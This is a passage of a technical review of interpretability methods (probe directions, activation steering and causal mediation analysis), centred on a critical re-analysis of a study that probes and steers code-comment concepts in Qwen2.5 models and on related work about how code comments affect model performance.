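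Researchers can also use these versions to build the direction. If the uncommented half of each pair contains the comment's sentence as a string, most of the effect of length and wording cancels in the difference of means. But the two halves then differ in whether they contain an extra string, so combining several kinds of replacement, each with a different side effect, is safer.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much a prompt's wording affects the direction found for a concept. The concept was whether a prompt announces a test of the model. Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and wrapped each pair around the same task text. Across ten models, directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those from different pairs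 had a similarity of 0.37 (an angle of about 68 degrees). Only 27 percent of the variance in the directions was common to all the wordings.

A direction can therefore be almost perfectly reproducible and still depend mostly on how the researcher built the pairs. In Noël's experiment, changing the wording for ordinary use reversed a conclusion. Larger Qwen models separated test prompts from ordinary ones better with one wording (correlation of 0.94 with the logarithm of model size) and worse with another (−0.82).

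Imani and colleagues made all their pairs by deleting comments, which is like using a single pair of wordings. Their probes were more accurate for Javadocs than for shorter kinds of comment. This may mean that the models represent Javadocs more clearly, but a probe that partly detects length would produce the same ranking, because deleting a Javadoc usually removes more text.

### Testing a rival explanation by steering

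Researchers can also test a rival explanation by steering in a setting where it predicts a different result. A direction for explaining things by analogy, for example, might merely make the text simpler. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) tested this by applying the direction to creative writing prompts that don't invite analogies. The outputs contained more analogies, stayed fluent and grew from 49 to 57 tokens on average. The extra analogies are good evidence that the direction represents the intended concept, but the extra length is weaker evidence against simplification, since simple text can be long.

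A mismatch between the text used to find a direction and the text used for steering can also mislead. It did so in Sadeghi and Becker's sentiment experiment, where the probe used 120 words of a review but steering acted on a prompt with only the first 24. Imani and colleagues introduced a similar mismatch when they trained the comment probes on files from Apache projects but applied them to benchmark prompts.

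A probe can also put much of its weight on noise. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows that probes fitted by least squares, with no penalty on large weights, tend to rely on directions in which the hidden states hardly vary. Such a direction usually fails to replicate on a separate sample of prompts, and swapping its values between two runs does not change the output as it should. The comment probes are partly protected because the software that Imani and colleagues used penalises large weights by default.

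### Forgetting one concept while keeping others

*CausaLM* described the confounding problem for language models in 2020. Its example is a classifier that labels news articles as positive or negative. Articles about a controversial politician may contain more negative adjectives, so comparing articles with and without these adjectives mixes their effect with the effect of the politician. The politician is a confounder, something that affects both the property under study and the result.

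The method trains a second copy of BERT to forget the adjectives while remembering the politician. It continues BERT's usual training with two additional tasks, and minimises

$$L = L_{\text{language}} + L_{\text{control}} - \lambda L_{\text{treated}}$$

Here $L_{\text{language}}$ is the error on BERT's original tasks, and $L_{\text{control}}$ is the error in predicting the concept to keep. The last term has a minus sign because BERT should become less useful for predicting the concept to forget. A separate classifier learns to predict that concept, while BERT's weights change to raise the classifier's error. The number $\lambda$ scales this term.

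The researchers then trained one classifier on the original BERT and another on the altered copy, and compared their predictions for the same texts. To check the results, they built sentences from templates in which they could swap a person's gender or race and leave everything else alone. The classifier had to identify the mood in each sentence. The effects below are the average change in its predictions, adding up the absolute changes in probability across all moods:

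| Concept | Link to mood in the training data | True effect | *CausaLM* | Repeated projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | none | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender | strong | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race | none | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race | strong | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

Repeated projection overestimated every effect, and when race had almost no effect, its estimate was about 40 times the true value. *CausaLM* says this is probably because the method does not protect other concepts. Comparing texts tended to underestimate effects. For adjectives in reviews, it gave an effect of 0.01 when the true effect was 0.397, while *CausaLM* gave 0.385.

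The method protects only the concepts the researcher lists. For comments, the list might include length, English prose and the quality of the code, but no list is certain to be complete. The method also compares two classifiers trained on different representations. The one without access to gender can learn to rely on other cues, so the difference between them is not quite the effect of gender inside one fixed model.

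Later work kept the central idea of comparing the model's output for a text with the output it would give if its hidden states lacked the concept. It mostly replaced retraining with edits made while the model runs, because retraining a large model takes a lot of compute and changes the model being studied. Researchers now use matched pairs or look for the smallest edit that removes the concept, as in *LEACE*, instead of listing concepts to protect.

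*Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, also does without concept labels. Its method sorts inputs by how the model behaves and learns a few features from them. It assumes that changing a single feature can turn one kind of behaviour into another. On artificial data with known causes, the learned features had a mean correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for the simpler methods. But nobody can verify the assumption for a real model. The method is also better suited to discovering what drives a behaviour than to testing a concept chosen in advance, such as "contains a comment", because that concept may not correspond to any of the learned features.

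### Crossing the text with the concept

Suppose the direction does stand for comments. To separate its effect from that of the comments' words, a researcher can test all four combinations of comments present or absent and concept on or off. Here are invented results for 100 programs, showing how many the model translates correctly:

| | Concept on | Concept off | Effect of the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
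| Comments present | 70 | 62 | 8 |
| Comments absent | 58 | 50 | 8 |
| **Effect of the text** | 12 | 12 | |

The model runs unaltered in two of the cells. With comments, the concept is on without intervention, and the model translates 70 programs correctly. Without comments, the concept is off, and the model translates 50. The researcher produces the other two cells by switching the concept off for commented files and on for stripped ones. Comments raise the score by 20 programs, 8 because they turn the concept on and 12 through other effects of the text, such as the information in the comments.

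Imani and colleagues used this design to study comments. It also suits the concept of security, where the text can be a written reminder to avoid vulnerabilities, and the concept of being tested, where the text is the cue that indicates a test.

### Direct and indirect effects

Statisticians call this kind of split mediation analysis. An indirect effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and a direct effect does not. Let $Y(t, m)$ be the score when the text is present ($t=1$) or absent ($t=0$) and the concept is at level $m$. Let $M(1)$ and $M(0)$ be the levels that the concept reaches by itself with and without the text. Then

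$$\text{indirect} = Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0)), \qquad \text{direct} = Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0))$$

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. The term $Y(1, M(0))$ is the outcome when the model processes a commented file with the concept held at its level in the stripped file. This combination doesn't occur in an unaltered run, so a researcher has to produce it by intervening on the hidden states.

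The invented results make the split look simpler than it usually is, because the concept has the same effect with and without comments. Suppose instead that the concept mainly makes the model pay more attention to comments. Switching it on in a stripped file would then achieve little, because there are no comments to attend to:

| | Concept on | Concept off | Effect of the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
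| Comments present | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| Comments absent | 52 | 50 | 2 |
| **Effect of the text** | 18 | 5 | |

The total effect is still 20 programs, but the concept now accounts for 15 of them in commented files and only 2 in stripped files. Both splits are valid, since 15 + 5 and 2 + 18 each make 20. *Nonparametric Bounds in Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) gives the two general formulas, which differ in whether the treatment is present or absent when the mediator changes. The formulas agree only if there is no interaction, so that the concept has the same effect with or without the text.

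When the concept and the text interact, the size of the indirect effect can depend on whether the researcher treats adding or deleting comments as the intervention. By the definition above, adding comments has an indirect effect of 15, but deleting them has an indirect effect of −2, not −15. Kawakami (2026), in *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis*, identifies this failure to reverse as a source of paradoxical interpretations. It is more informative here to report three parts separately: 2 programs from the concept alone, 5 from the text alone, and 13 that require both.

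### When the split fails

There is good reason to expect the prompt and steering to interact. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) varied both the prompt and the steering strength in Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt contained up to 128 example answers in the style of a persona, such as a narcissist, and the steering vector was a difference of means. They measured how likely the model was to answer the next yes-or-no question in character. The effects of the examples and the steering added up in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't. A formula based on this predicted the model's probabilities with a correlation of 0.98 at steering strengths that weren't used to fit it.

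Effects that add up in log-odds usually don't add up in probability. Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer start at −4, and the text and the concept each add 2. The probability of a correct answer is then 2 percent with neither, 12 percent with either one alone and 50 percent with both. The concept adds 10 percentage points without the text and 38 with it. Its share of the total effect is 21 percent in the first case and 79 percent in the second, although the text and the concept contribute equally in log-odds.

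Computing the split in log-odds would solve the problem in this example, but it may not for code, because a program's success depends on many tokens and a pass rate averages over programs of very different difficulty. Reporting all four cells is safer than reporting a single percentage "due to the concept".

The measured effect also depends on the strength of the switch. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) distinguishes controlled effects, where the researcher sets the mediator to a fixed level, from natural effects, where the mediator takes the level it would have had under the other treatment. Pushing a comment probe to a probability of 0.01 produces a controlled effect and can overshoot the level of real uncommented files. Suppose the push lowers the probe's score by 7.6, while deleting the comments lowers it by 5. If the effect is proportional to the shift and the push causes a loss of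 8 programs, the indirect effect is only about 5.3 programs.

The split also assumes that the switch changes the whole concept and nothing else. If some of the concept remains elsewhere in the hidden states, its effect is counted as part of the text's effect. Any other damage the switch does to the model is counted as part of the concept's effect.

The words of a comment also change the hidden states in early layers, and these changes affect both the later level of the concept and the output. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) explains that statisticians cannot recover natural direct and indirect effects from observed data when there is an earlier mediator of this kind, even if they have measured it. Researchers who can set hidden states avoid this problem, but they still have to hold the concept at the chosen level in every later layer where the model could rebuild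 it.

### Indirect effects on long outputs

An indirect effect is easy to measure when the answer is a single token. But a program may have hundreds of tokens, and no single one shows that the model took the comment into account. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the probability of an entire response.

They start with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?", and record the model's response to each. They then run the model on the prose prompt but replace the output of one attention head, $z$, with its output from the verse prompt. The score for that head is

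$$\log \pi(r_{\text{verse}} \mid p_{\text{prose}},\, z \leftarrow z_{\text{verse}}) \;-\; \log \pi(r_{\text{prose}} \mid p_{\text{prose}},\, z \leftarrow z_{\text{verse}})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to a full response $r$ after the prompt $p$. A high score means that this head alone goes a long way towards making the verse response more likely. Strictly, the effect is the difference between this score and the score without the replacement. Leaving out that subtraction doesn't change the ranking of the heads, because it is the same for all of them.

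For `finalPrice`, the two responses might be `return price - discount;` and `return Math.max(0, price - discount);`. The score would show which heads make the guarded version more likely when the comment is missing. Computing it doesn't require sampling new programs, but a correct program with different wording gets no credit.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested the method on refusing requests, reducing flattery and writing verse, in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. They used the scores to choose which heads to steer, and another language model judged the results. Averaged over all settings, steering succeeded 40 percent of the time with heads chosen by this method, 34 percent with heads chosen by probes and 27 percent with random heads. A faster approximation based on gradients also reached 40 percent. But in one of the three ways of steering the Qwen model towards verse,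 heads chosen by probes succeeded 45 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the new method.

These results support the ranking of heads, but they don't test whether the scores measure indirect effects accurately. The scores also depend on the prompt pairs. One refusal pair contrasts "Instructions to plant a bomb" with "Instructions to plant a flower", which differ in topic as well as harmfulness, so a head that carries only the topic could score well.

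### When comments and code disagree

In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) investigated what happens when a comment or function name contradicts the code. Of the experiments on code that copy hidden states between runs, theirs is the most detailed.

The study used 45 sets of three short Python programs. In the first version, the description and the code agree. The second version changes the description, for example by replacing "even" with "odd". The third keeps the first version's description but changes the code, for example by replacing a 0 with a 1 in the test for even numbers. Each change affects only one or two places and keeps the number of tokens the same in every model, so each token in one version has a counterpart in the others.

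The models were CodeLlama-7B-Python and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. In one task, they predicted what the program would output. In the other, they wrote three unit tests, short checks that state the expected result for a given input. The table shows the percentage of predictions and tests that matched what the code actually did:

| Model | Task | Description and code agree | Description changed | Code changed |
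|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | Output | 89 | 44 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 | Output | 84 | 64 | 44 |
| Mistral | Output | 73 | 33 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5 | Output | 78 | 36 | 33 |
| CodeLlama | Tests | 81–82 | 50 | 37 |
| Llama 3.1 | Tests | 90 | 71 | 49 |
| Mistral | Tests | 78 | 51 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5 | Tests | 83 | 63 | 53 |

Accuracy at predicting outputs fell by an average of 39.7 percentage points. Many of the wrong answers matched what the misleading description implied, and for some combinations of model and conflict these made up as much as 49 percent of all answers. Between 18 and 42 percent of the unit tests also followed the description. Up to 15 percent used inputs for which the description and the code gave the same result, so those tests pass and would not show a developer that anything is wrong.

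Abdelsalam and colleagues chose the programs in a way that exaggerates the losses. They kept a pair only if at least one of the four models answered correctly when the description and code agreed and followed the description when they conflicted. For each kind of conflict, this guarantees that at least 45 of the 180 output predictions go from right to wrong, which is 25 percentage points. The losses beyond that are still considerable, and the unit tests, which were not used to select pairs, show a similar pattern. But the figures don't measure how often conflicts mislead models in ordinary code, and the significance tests for output prediction don't account for the selection.

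### Where the conflict appears inside the model

To find where the misleading information travels, Abdelsalam and colleagues patched one hidden state at a time from the run on one program of a pair into the run on the other. They measured how far this moved the model's preference between the two possible answers. If $m$ is the difference between the scores of the two answers,

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{unpatched}}}{m_{\text{other run}} - m_{\text{unpatched}}}$$

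A recovery of 0 means that the replacement changed nothing, and 1 means that the preference became the same as in the other run.

For output prediction, the information appeared in three places. At the changed word or number, recovery peaked at around layer 2 (median 1.01). At a few tokens between that point and the last token, it peaked at around layers 10 and 11 (median 0.52). At the last token, just before the answer, it peaked between layers 23 and 26 (median 1.00). In one example with Qwen2.5, the description said "odd" but the code tested for even numbers. The information appeared first at "odd", then at the 0 in the test for evenness, and finally at the last token.

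The design almost guarantees the values near 1. The two programs differ only in the changed tokens, so replacing those tokens' hidden states in an early layer nearly turns one run into the other. At the final layer, the last token's hidden state alone determines the next token. The more informative result is that few of the tokens in between matter. In half the runs, at most one of them reached a recovery of 0.3, the threshold for counting it, so the misleading word does not affect all later tokens equally.

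For the unit tests, Abdelsalam and colleagues gave the model the start of a test it had written, such as `assert compute(4) ==`, and examined which expected value it was most likely to produce. Recovery peaked first at tokens in the original program, around layers 8 to 10, then at tokens in the test, around layers 11 to 13, before reaching the final position. This suggests an additional stage in which the model moves information about the program into the test before it writes the expected value.

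### Copying a hidden state or moving along a direction

Replacing an entire hidden state does not require assuming that the concept is a direction. The replacement comes from a real input, so it is less likely to be a state the model could never produce, although it may not fit the unaltered states around it. By testing each position and layer separately, researchers can see when the information moves from the comment to the rest of the program.

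The disadvantage is that the replacement transfers everything that differs between the two runs at that position. When the change is from "even" to "odd", this includes the word, its meaning and any conclusion the model has drawn from it. Researchers can't separate the effects of these from the result, or conclude that the model has a general concept of a misleading comment. With a concept direction, they can test one named property, use the direction on new programs that have no matched counterpart, and vary its strength.

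Deleting a comment makes this kind of patching difficult because the stripped file has fewer tokens, so many hidden states have no counterpart. Replacing the comment with unused code of equal length solves this and also controls for length. A researcher can then copy the whole hidden state at one position from the commented run, and separately copy only its value along the comment direction. Suppose copying the whole state raises the score of the guarded `return` line by 10 points relative to the unguarded one, while copying only the value along the direction raises it by 2. Most of the comment's effect at that position would then come from something other than the measured concept, such as the information that the price must not fall below zero.

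## Code comments as a worked case

In a study released in December 2025, Imani and colleagues trained probes to detect code comments, switched the detected concepts on and off, and measured how well three models completed, translated and revised Java code. They report performance changes from −90 to +67 percent. The 67 percent gain amounts to two programs. The 90 percent loss is probably due more to extra text around the answers than to worse code.

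### Models, concepts and probes

The three models belong to the Qwen2.5 family and have 32 billion parameters each: a code model (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct), a general model (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) and a reasoning model (QwQ-32B), which generates written reasoning before its answer. To fit the models on a graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory, the researchers used compressed versions that store each weight in 4 bits.

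The paper's four concepts were comments of any kind, Javadocs, inline comments and multiline comments (runs of consecutive inline ones). It defined a Javadoc as any block that opens with `/*`, closes with `*/` and spans several lines. This definition is loose, since real Javadocs open with `/**`. It also covers the licence notice at the top of Apache projects' source files, so the Javadoc probe may partly detect legal text.

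For each concept, the researchers drew about 750 records from their Apache files, kept half for testing and trained the probes on growing portions of the rest. The general concept was the easiest to detect. In the reasoning model, median accuracy across layers was 97 percent even with the smallest training set. For Javadocs, the median was 96 percent in the code model with 76 training pairs. For inline and multiline comments, the median reached only 84 percent with the full training set. With the smallest set, the median was 63 percent for multiline comments and 52 percent for inline comments, barely better than guessing.

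The researchers switched a concept off in commented code by pushing a probe's probability to 0.01, and switched it on in code without comments by pushing the probability to 0.99. They did this at every layer where the probe's test accuracy was above 0.84.

### Three tasks and small samples

For translation, the models rewrote whole Java programs in Python, C, C++ and Go, but the paper prints only the Python results. The refinement task and its scores come from *Exploring the Potential of ChatGPT in Automated Code Refinement* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2023). One of these scores, trimmed BLEU, removes irrelevant text from the output before comparing it with the reference.

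| Task | Cases with comments | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | 1,046 of 2,139 | 281 |
| Refinement | 103 of 14,945 | 81 |
| Translation | 47 of 200 | 43 |

Imani and colleagues chose the sample sizes for 95 percent confidence and a 5 percent margin of error. That rule makes each sample representative of the commented cases in its benchmark, but doesn't ensure that it is large enough to detect an effect. With 43 programs, only a large effect would be detectable. The samples for individual comment types are even smaller. The translation sample has 12 programs with Javadocs, and the refinement sample has none.

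### What the researchers report

In translation, switching a comment concept off raised the success rate in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and concept. The largest relative gain, 67 percent, came from switching off Javadocs in the general model, but doing the same in the code model lowered its success rate by 12.5 percent. The effects of switching concepts on ranged from a 30 percent gain in the code model to a 17 percent loss in the reasoning model.

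The results for completion were mostly the opposite. Switching concepts off tended to lower the number of exact matches, by up to 15 percent. Switching them on reduced the code model's exact matches by 19 to 22 percent but increased the reasoning model's by up to 19 percent. In refinement, switching concepts off lowered every model's BLEU score, by about 90 percent for the reasoning model.

Imani and colleagues conclude that the models represent comments as distinct concepts, and that these concepts affect the models' behavior, helping in some tasks and hurting in others. They advise developers to write several types of comment, since nobody can predict which type a given model relies on. They also suggest that programming tools could switch concepts on or off to suit the task.

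### Ten instructions for the same code

The three tasks use different code, so a difference between them could come from the code instead of the task. Imani and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment without any intervention. They gave each model the same commented snippets with ten different instructions, such as "Fix the bug in the following code snippet to make it work as intended". They then averaged the probe's probability over all snippets and layers. These are the averages for the general concept:

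| Instruction | Code model | General model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Refactoring | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Test generation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Vulnerability detection | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Fault localisation | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Documentation | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Program repair | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Translation | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
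| Summarisation | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Completion | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

Across the 12 combinations of four concepts and three models, summarisation had the highest average in 5 and completion had the lowest in 6. The researchers infer that summarisation activates comment concepts most strongly and completion most weakly. The result is fairly regular for completion but not for summarisation. For the general concept, summarisation has the highest average in none of the models and the lowest in the general model.

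Every one of these snippets contains a comment, so a probe that detects comments should give a probability near 1 under any instruction. In the general model the average for summarisation is 0.25, so the probe mostly classifies commented code as uncommented. The instruction may weaken the concept at the last token, or the probe may misclassify prompts that contain an instruction because it was trained on plain Java files. Running the same snippets without their comments under each instruction would help to tell these explanations apart. If the average fell from 0.25 to 0.05, the probe would still be tracking comments, and if it didn't change, the probe would no longer be tracking them.

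### Counting the translations

The study expresses every change relative to the starting score, which hides how few programs are involved. On the 12 programs with Javadocs, the 67 percent gain is a rise from 3 correct programs to 5, or from 25 to 41.67 percent. Even if the intervention fixed two programs and broke none, which is the most favourable case, the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.5.

The 30 percent gain, from 20 of 43 programs to 26, is more substantial. The p-value is 0.03 if the intervention fixed six programs and broke none, but 0.07 if it fixed seven and broke one. The paper does not report how many programs each intervention fixed and broke, so readers can't tell which case applies.

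No other change in the translation table exceeds six programs. With 24 comparisons in that table, no result is significant under Holm's correction unless the smallest p-value is about 0.002 or less. A p-value that low would take ten fixed programs and none broken, so none of the translation results could be significant.

The study lists 15 translation programs with inline comments and 16 with multiline comments, but its success rates imply the reverse. The 56.25 percent rate for inline comments is 9 of 16, and the 33.33 percent rate for multiline comments is 5 of 15. Neither rate is possible with the listed number of programs. The two labels were probably swapped, which doesn't affect any of the conclusions.

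For the general concept, the counts of correct translations out of 43 fill all four cells of the two-by-two design:

| Model | Comments present | Present, concept off | Comments removed | Removed, concept on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 22 | 23 | 20 | 26 |
| General | 17 | 21 | 18 | 22 |
| Reasoning | 33 | 37 | 36 | 30 |

The general model translates four more programs correctly when the concept is switched off, and also four more when it is switched on. If the concept itself helped or hurt translation regardless of the text, one intervention should have raised the count and the other lowered it. The result could be chance, or the general model could benefit from being disturbed in either direction.

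The reasoning model's results are more coherent. Its count rises by three when the comments are deleted and by four when they stay but the concept is off. Switching the concept on without comments lowers it by six. These changes are what one would expect if the concept interfered with translation. But this is the only model whose output the researchers sampled at random, so its counts are the least certain.

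### What happened to the BLEU score

The 90 percent loss comes from the reasoning model in code refinement. On the 17 cases with multiline comments, switching that concept off lowered BLEU from 70.57 to 6.90 but raised trimmed BLEU from 72.44 to 82.23. A model writing worse code would likely score lower on both. This suggests that the model still produced the answers but surrounded them with a lot of other text.

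We can roughly estimate how much extra text there was from the BLEU scores. BLEU measures the share of token runs in the output that match the reference, so text that matches nothing lowers the score in proportion to its length. A drop from 82.23 to 6.90 would therefore mean that the full output was about 12 times as long as the part left after trimming. Without the intervention, the two scores were less than two points apart, so there was little to trim.

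The extra text may come from the model's own reasoning. A scoring script has to remove this reasoning before it compares the answer with the reference, and an intervention that disrupts the boundary between reasoning and answer could leave thousands of extra words in the scored text. This is a guess, because the paper reports no output lengths. It also states that exact match did not change in any refinement condition, so there is no sign that the interventions changed how many revisions were entirely right.

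Pushing in the opposite direction did similar damage. These are the scores for the general concept on all 81 cases, before and after each intervention:

| Model | Intervention | BLEU | Trimmed BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Comments present, concept off | 70.47 → 45.90 | 81.04 → 81.85 |
| Code | Comments removed, concept on | 57.53 → 44.79 | 62.90 → 81.94 |
| General | Comments present, concept off | 82.76 → 66.28 | 86.69 → 81.13 |
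| General | Comments removed, concept on | 62.93 → 68.61 | 64.71 → 82.26 |
| Reasoning | Comments present, concept off | 72.89 → 8.34 | 77.81 → 77.93 |
| Reasoning | Comments removed, concept on | 59.82 → 7.00 | 61.05 → 55.21 |

The reasoning model's BLEU score falls to about 8 when the comment concept is switched off and to 7 when it is switched on. If the model needed the concept for a high score, switching it on should not have lowered the score. The simplest explanation is that a large push in either direction disrupts the format of the model's output. The code model's score drops less, to near 45 in both cases.

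The general model is the exception, and its results give the study's best support for the researchers' interpretation. Deleting the comments lowers its BLEU score by 19.8 points. Switching the concept off while keeping the comments lowers it by 16.5, and switching the concept on without the comments raises it by 5.7. Trimmed BLEU changes in the same directions. This pattern would appear if the concept accounted for part of the comments' benefit.

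Even here, it is unclear what the benefit consists of. A revised method usually shares most of its lines with the original, so a model can score well by copying the code and ignoring the reviewer. If the reference answers contain comments, a model can also score higher by writing comments of its own. Counting the comments in the output would have been an easy way to test whether switching the concept on makes a model write more of them.

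### The two-by-two design applied to completion

Completion has the largest sample and a stricter score than BLEU. Only the general concept allows a clean two-by-two comparison, because the figures for commented code cover only the cases with the relevant type of comment, while the comment-free figures cover the whole sample. For Javadocs, the commented-code figures cover 227 cases and the comment-free figures cover 281.

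Here are the exact matches out of 281 for the general concept:

| Model | Comments present | Present, concept off | Comments removed | Removed, concept on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 39 | 37 | 36 | 29 |
| General | 51 | 51 | 45 | 48 |
| Reasoning | 39 | 37 | 32 | 33 |

Comments raise the code model's count of completions from 36 to 39. If this gain came from the concept, switching the concept off in commented files should lower the count to about 36, and switching it on in files stripped of comments should raise it to about 39. Switching it off lowers the count to 37, close to the prediction, but switching it on lowers the count from 36 to 29 instead of raising it.

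The clearest effect in the code model is the damage from switching the concept on, and real comments cause no similar damage. The drop from 36 to 29 completions has a p-value of 0.016 if the intervention broke seven completions and fixed none, and a higher p-value otherwise. The benefit to be explained is tiny, a difference of three completions with a p-value of at least 0.25. The concept may be useful only when there are comments to attend to, in which case switching it on in a stripped file directs the model toward something that isn't there.

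Together, the three models produce 129 exact matches with comments and 113 without. Switching the concept off in commented files lowers the total by 4, and switching it on in stripped files lowers it by 3. Most of the 16 extra matches therefore seem to come from the comments' text, although the totals count each case three times and the models differ.

A second score fits the defender's reply better. It checks whether the completion contains the same identifiers (names of variables, functions and so on) as the reference, in the same order. On this score, the reasoning model gets 78 cases right with comments and 66 without. With comments present and the concept off, it gets 69, so the concept would account for 9 of the 12 extra cases. Switching the concept on without comments leaves the count at 66. The concept may help this model use comments when they are present. But this is one pattern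 among many in the results, and it appears only weakly in the same model's exact matches.

The four concepts also serve as a crude control for one another. With the general, Javadoc, inline and multiline concepts switched on in stripped files, the code model gets 29, 29, 28 and 29 exact matches. In refinement, the reasoning model gets BLEU scores between 7.00 and 7.44 with the three concepts tested. Either the directions are nearly the same, and the study has not isolated different types of comment, or different directions reduce performance by similar amounts. The paper does not report the angles between the directions, which would help distinguish these explanations.

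### The controls and repeated runs

Pushing the model in random directions would have addressed this directly. Imani and colleagues considered doing so but decided it was unnecessary, because two earlier studies had shown that pushes guided by a probe reliably steer models towards or away from a concept such as safety.

This argument is weak because success with one concept in one set of models does not show that a push along another concept's direction, in different models and on different tasks, has more effect than a random push of the same size. One of the two studies, *Do LLMs Internally “Know” When They Follow Instructions?*, also compared its direction with random changes. Adding random pushes would have taken a moderate amount of extra work. The researchers count 36 experiments, from three models, three tasks and four settings. One random push for commented code and another for stripped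 code would have raised the total to 54.

Their case for single runs is better, since ten runs at a higher temperature would have meant 360 experiments, more than their resources allowed. A single run per condition is reasonable for the code model and the general model, which ran at temperature zero, but the results are still uncertain because there are only 43 or 281 cases.

The paper gives conflicting temperatures for the reasoning model. The setup section lists 0.6, which the model's developers recommend to prevent endless repetition, but the limitations section lists zero for every model. If 0.6 is right, even two unaltered runs would differ. If each of the 43 translations had an 80 percent chance of success on every attempt, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 3.7 programs, compared with the observed changes of four and six. Some programs are probably easier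 and others harder, which would reduce the variation but not eliminate it. The researchers could have repeated only the reasoning model's 12 experiments ten times, which would have brought the total to 144, or repeated just its unaltered runs.

The paper defines the vector to be shifted as the hidden state of the input's last token, but it also does not specify whether the shift continues as the model writes its answer. If the shift stops at that token, the model can still use information from the comments, so a small effect of switching the concept off would be weak evidence that the concept doesn't matter. Shifting every new token is a much stronger intervention and would push each step of the answer towards an extreme probability. This could more easily explain why the reasoning model wrote so much extra text.

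### Studies that change only the text

Most studies of comments edit the model's input rather than its hidden states. Imani and colleagues review earlier studies, which disagree on whether comments help. Nikiema and colleagues found that including comments had no significant effect on how well models understood obfuscated code. In RepoQA, a benchmark for understanding long stretches of code, most models performed better with comments removed, but Google's Gemini did not. Macke and Doyle found that incorrect comments made models substantially worse at generating unit tests, while missing or incomplete comments had little effect.

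Differences in what the comments say explain part of this disagreement. In *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, Vitale, Scalabrino and Guglielmi (2026) had GPT-3.5 describe many Java methods in five sentences each, covering what the method does, why it exists, how it works, how to use it and which properties it guarantees. They then trained two small models to fix bugs, with and without these comments, and tested each version on 11,637 methods.

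| Model | Comments in training | Fixed exactly, no comments in input | Fixed exactly, comments in input |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | no | 3.26% | 3.73% |
| CodeT5+ | yes | 2.78% | 9.80% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | no | 5.57% | 7.90% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | yes | 5.09% | 12.77% |

Comments helped every version, most of all when the model had been trained to use them. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, went from 6.11 to 8.63 percent. These gains are larger than a developer could expect, because GPT-3.5 wrote the comments from the corrected code, so they could reveal part of the fix. When Vitale and colleagues used comments written from the buggy code, the gain vanished. CodeT5+ fixed 2.92 percent of methods if trained without comments and 2.67 percent if trained with them, slightly less than with no comments at all. These inputs also contained comments, so the presence of comments alone can't have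 produced the earlier gains.

In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) separated form from content more thoroughly. They took blocks of comments that three stronger models had written at the head of their own solutions to programming problems, and placed them at the start of four weaker models' answers to the same problems. When the stronger model's solution was correct, its comments raised the weaker model's pass@1 by an average of 17.2 percentage points, and the gain was significant in all 12 pairings. Comments from failed solutions gave no reliable gain, but those problems were so hard that the weaker models rarely solved them anyway.

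The more telling test kept the problems the same. A language model rewrote each correct block so that it was wrong in exactly one place, such as the name of the algorithm, while preserving its length and tone. These are the pass@1 scores in percent with blocks from Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite:

| Weaker model | No block | Correct block | One error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6 | 70.8 | 48.2 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 43.9 | 58.3 | 41.9 |
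| CodeGeeX4-9B | 26.4 | 52.3 | 28.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 71.3 | 85.2 | 74.2 |

A single error in the comments removed all or most of the gain. Comments written for a different problem lowered pass@1 by 20.8 points on average, and random text of the same length lowered it by 17.9. Shuffling the lines of a correct comment block kept about two thirds of its benefit, so the models seem to have used the lines more as separate hints than as a step-by-step argument.

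Pan and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Java and C# classes inside real repositories. In Java, correct comments turned 41 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures across the four models (p = 0.001). On the same tasks, correct comments did better than comments written for other tasks in 75 cases and worse in 9 in Java, and better in 20 and worse in 2 in C#.

These results make a large benefit from the mere presence of comments unlikely, at least in writing new code and fixing bugs, but a smaller benefit is still possible. An incorrect step may mislead the model about as much as the presence of a comment helps it, so that the two effects cancel. Intervening on the comment concept while leaving the incorrect block in place could test this, which no edit to the text can do.

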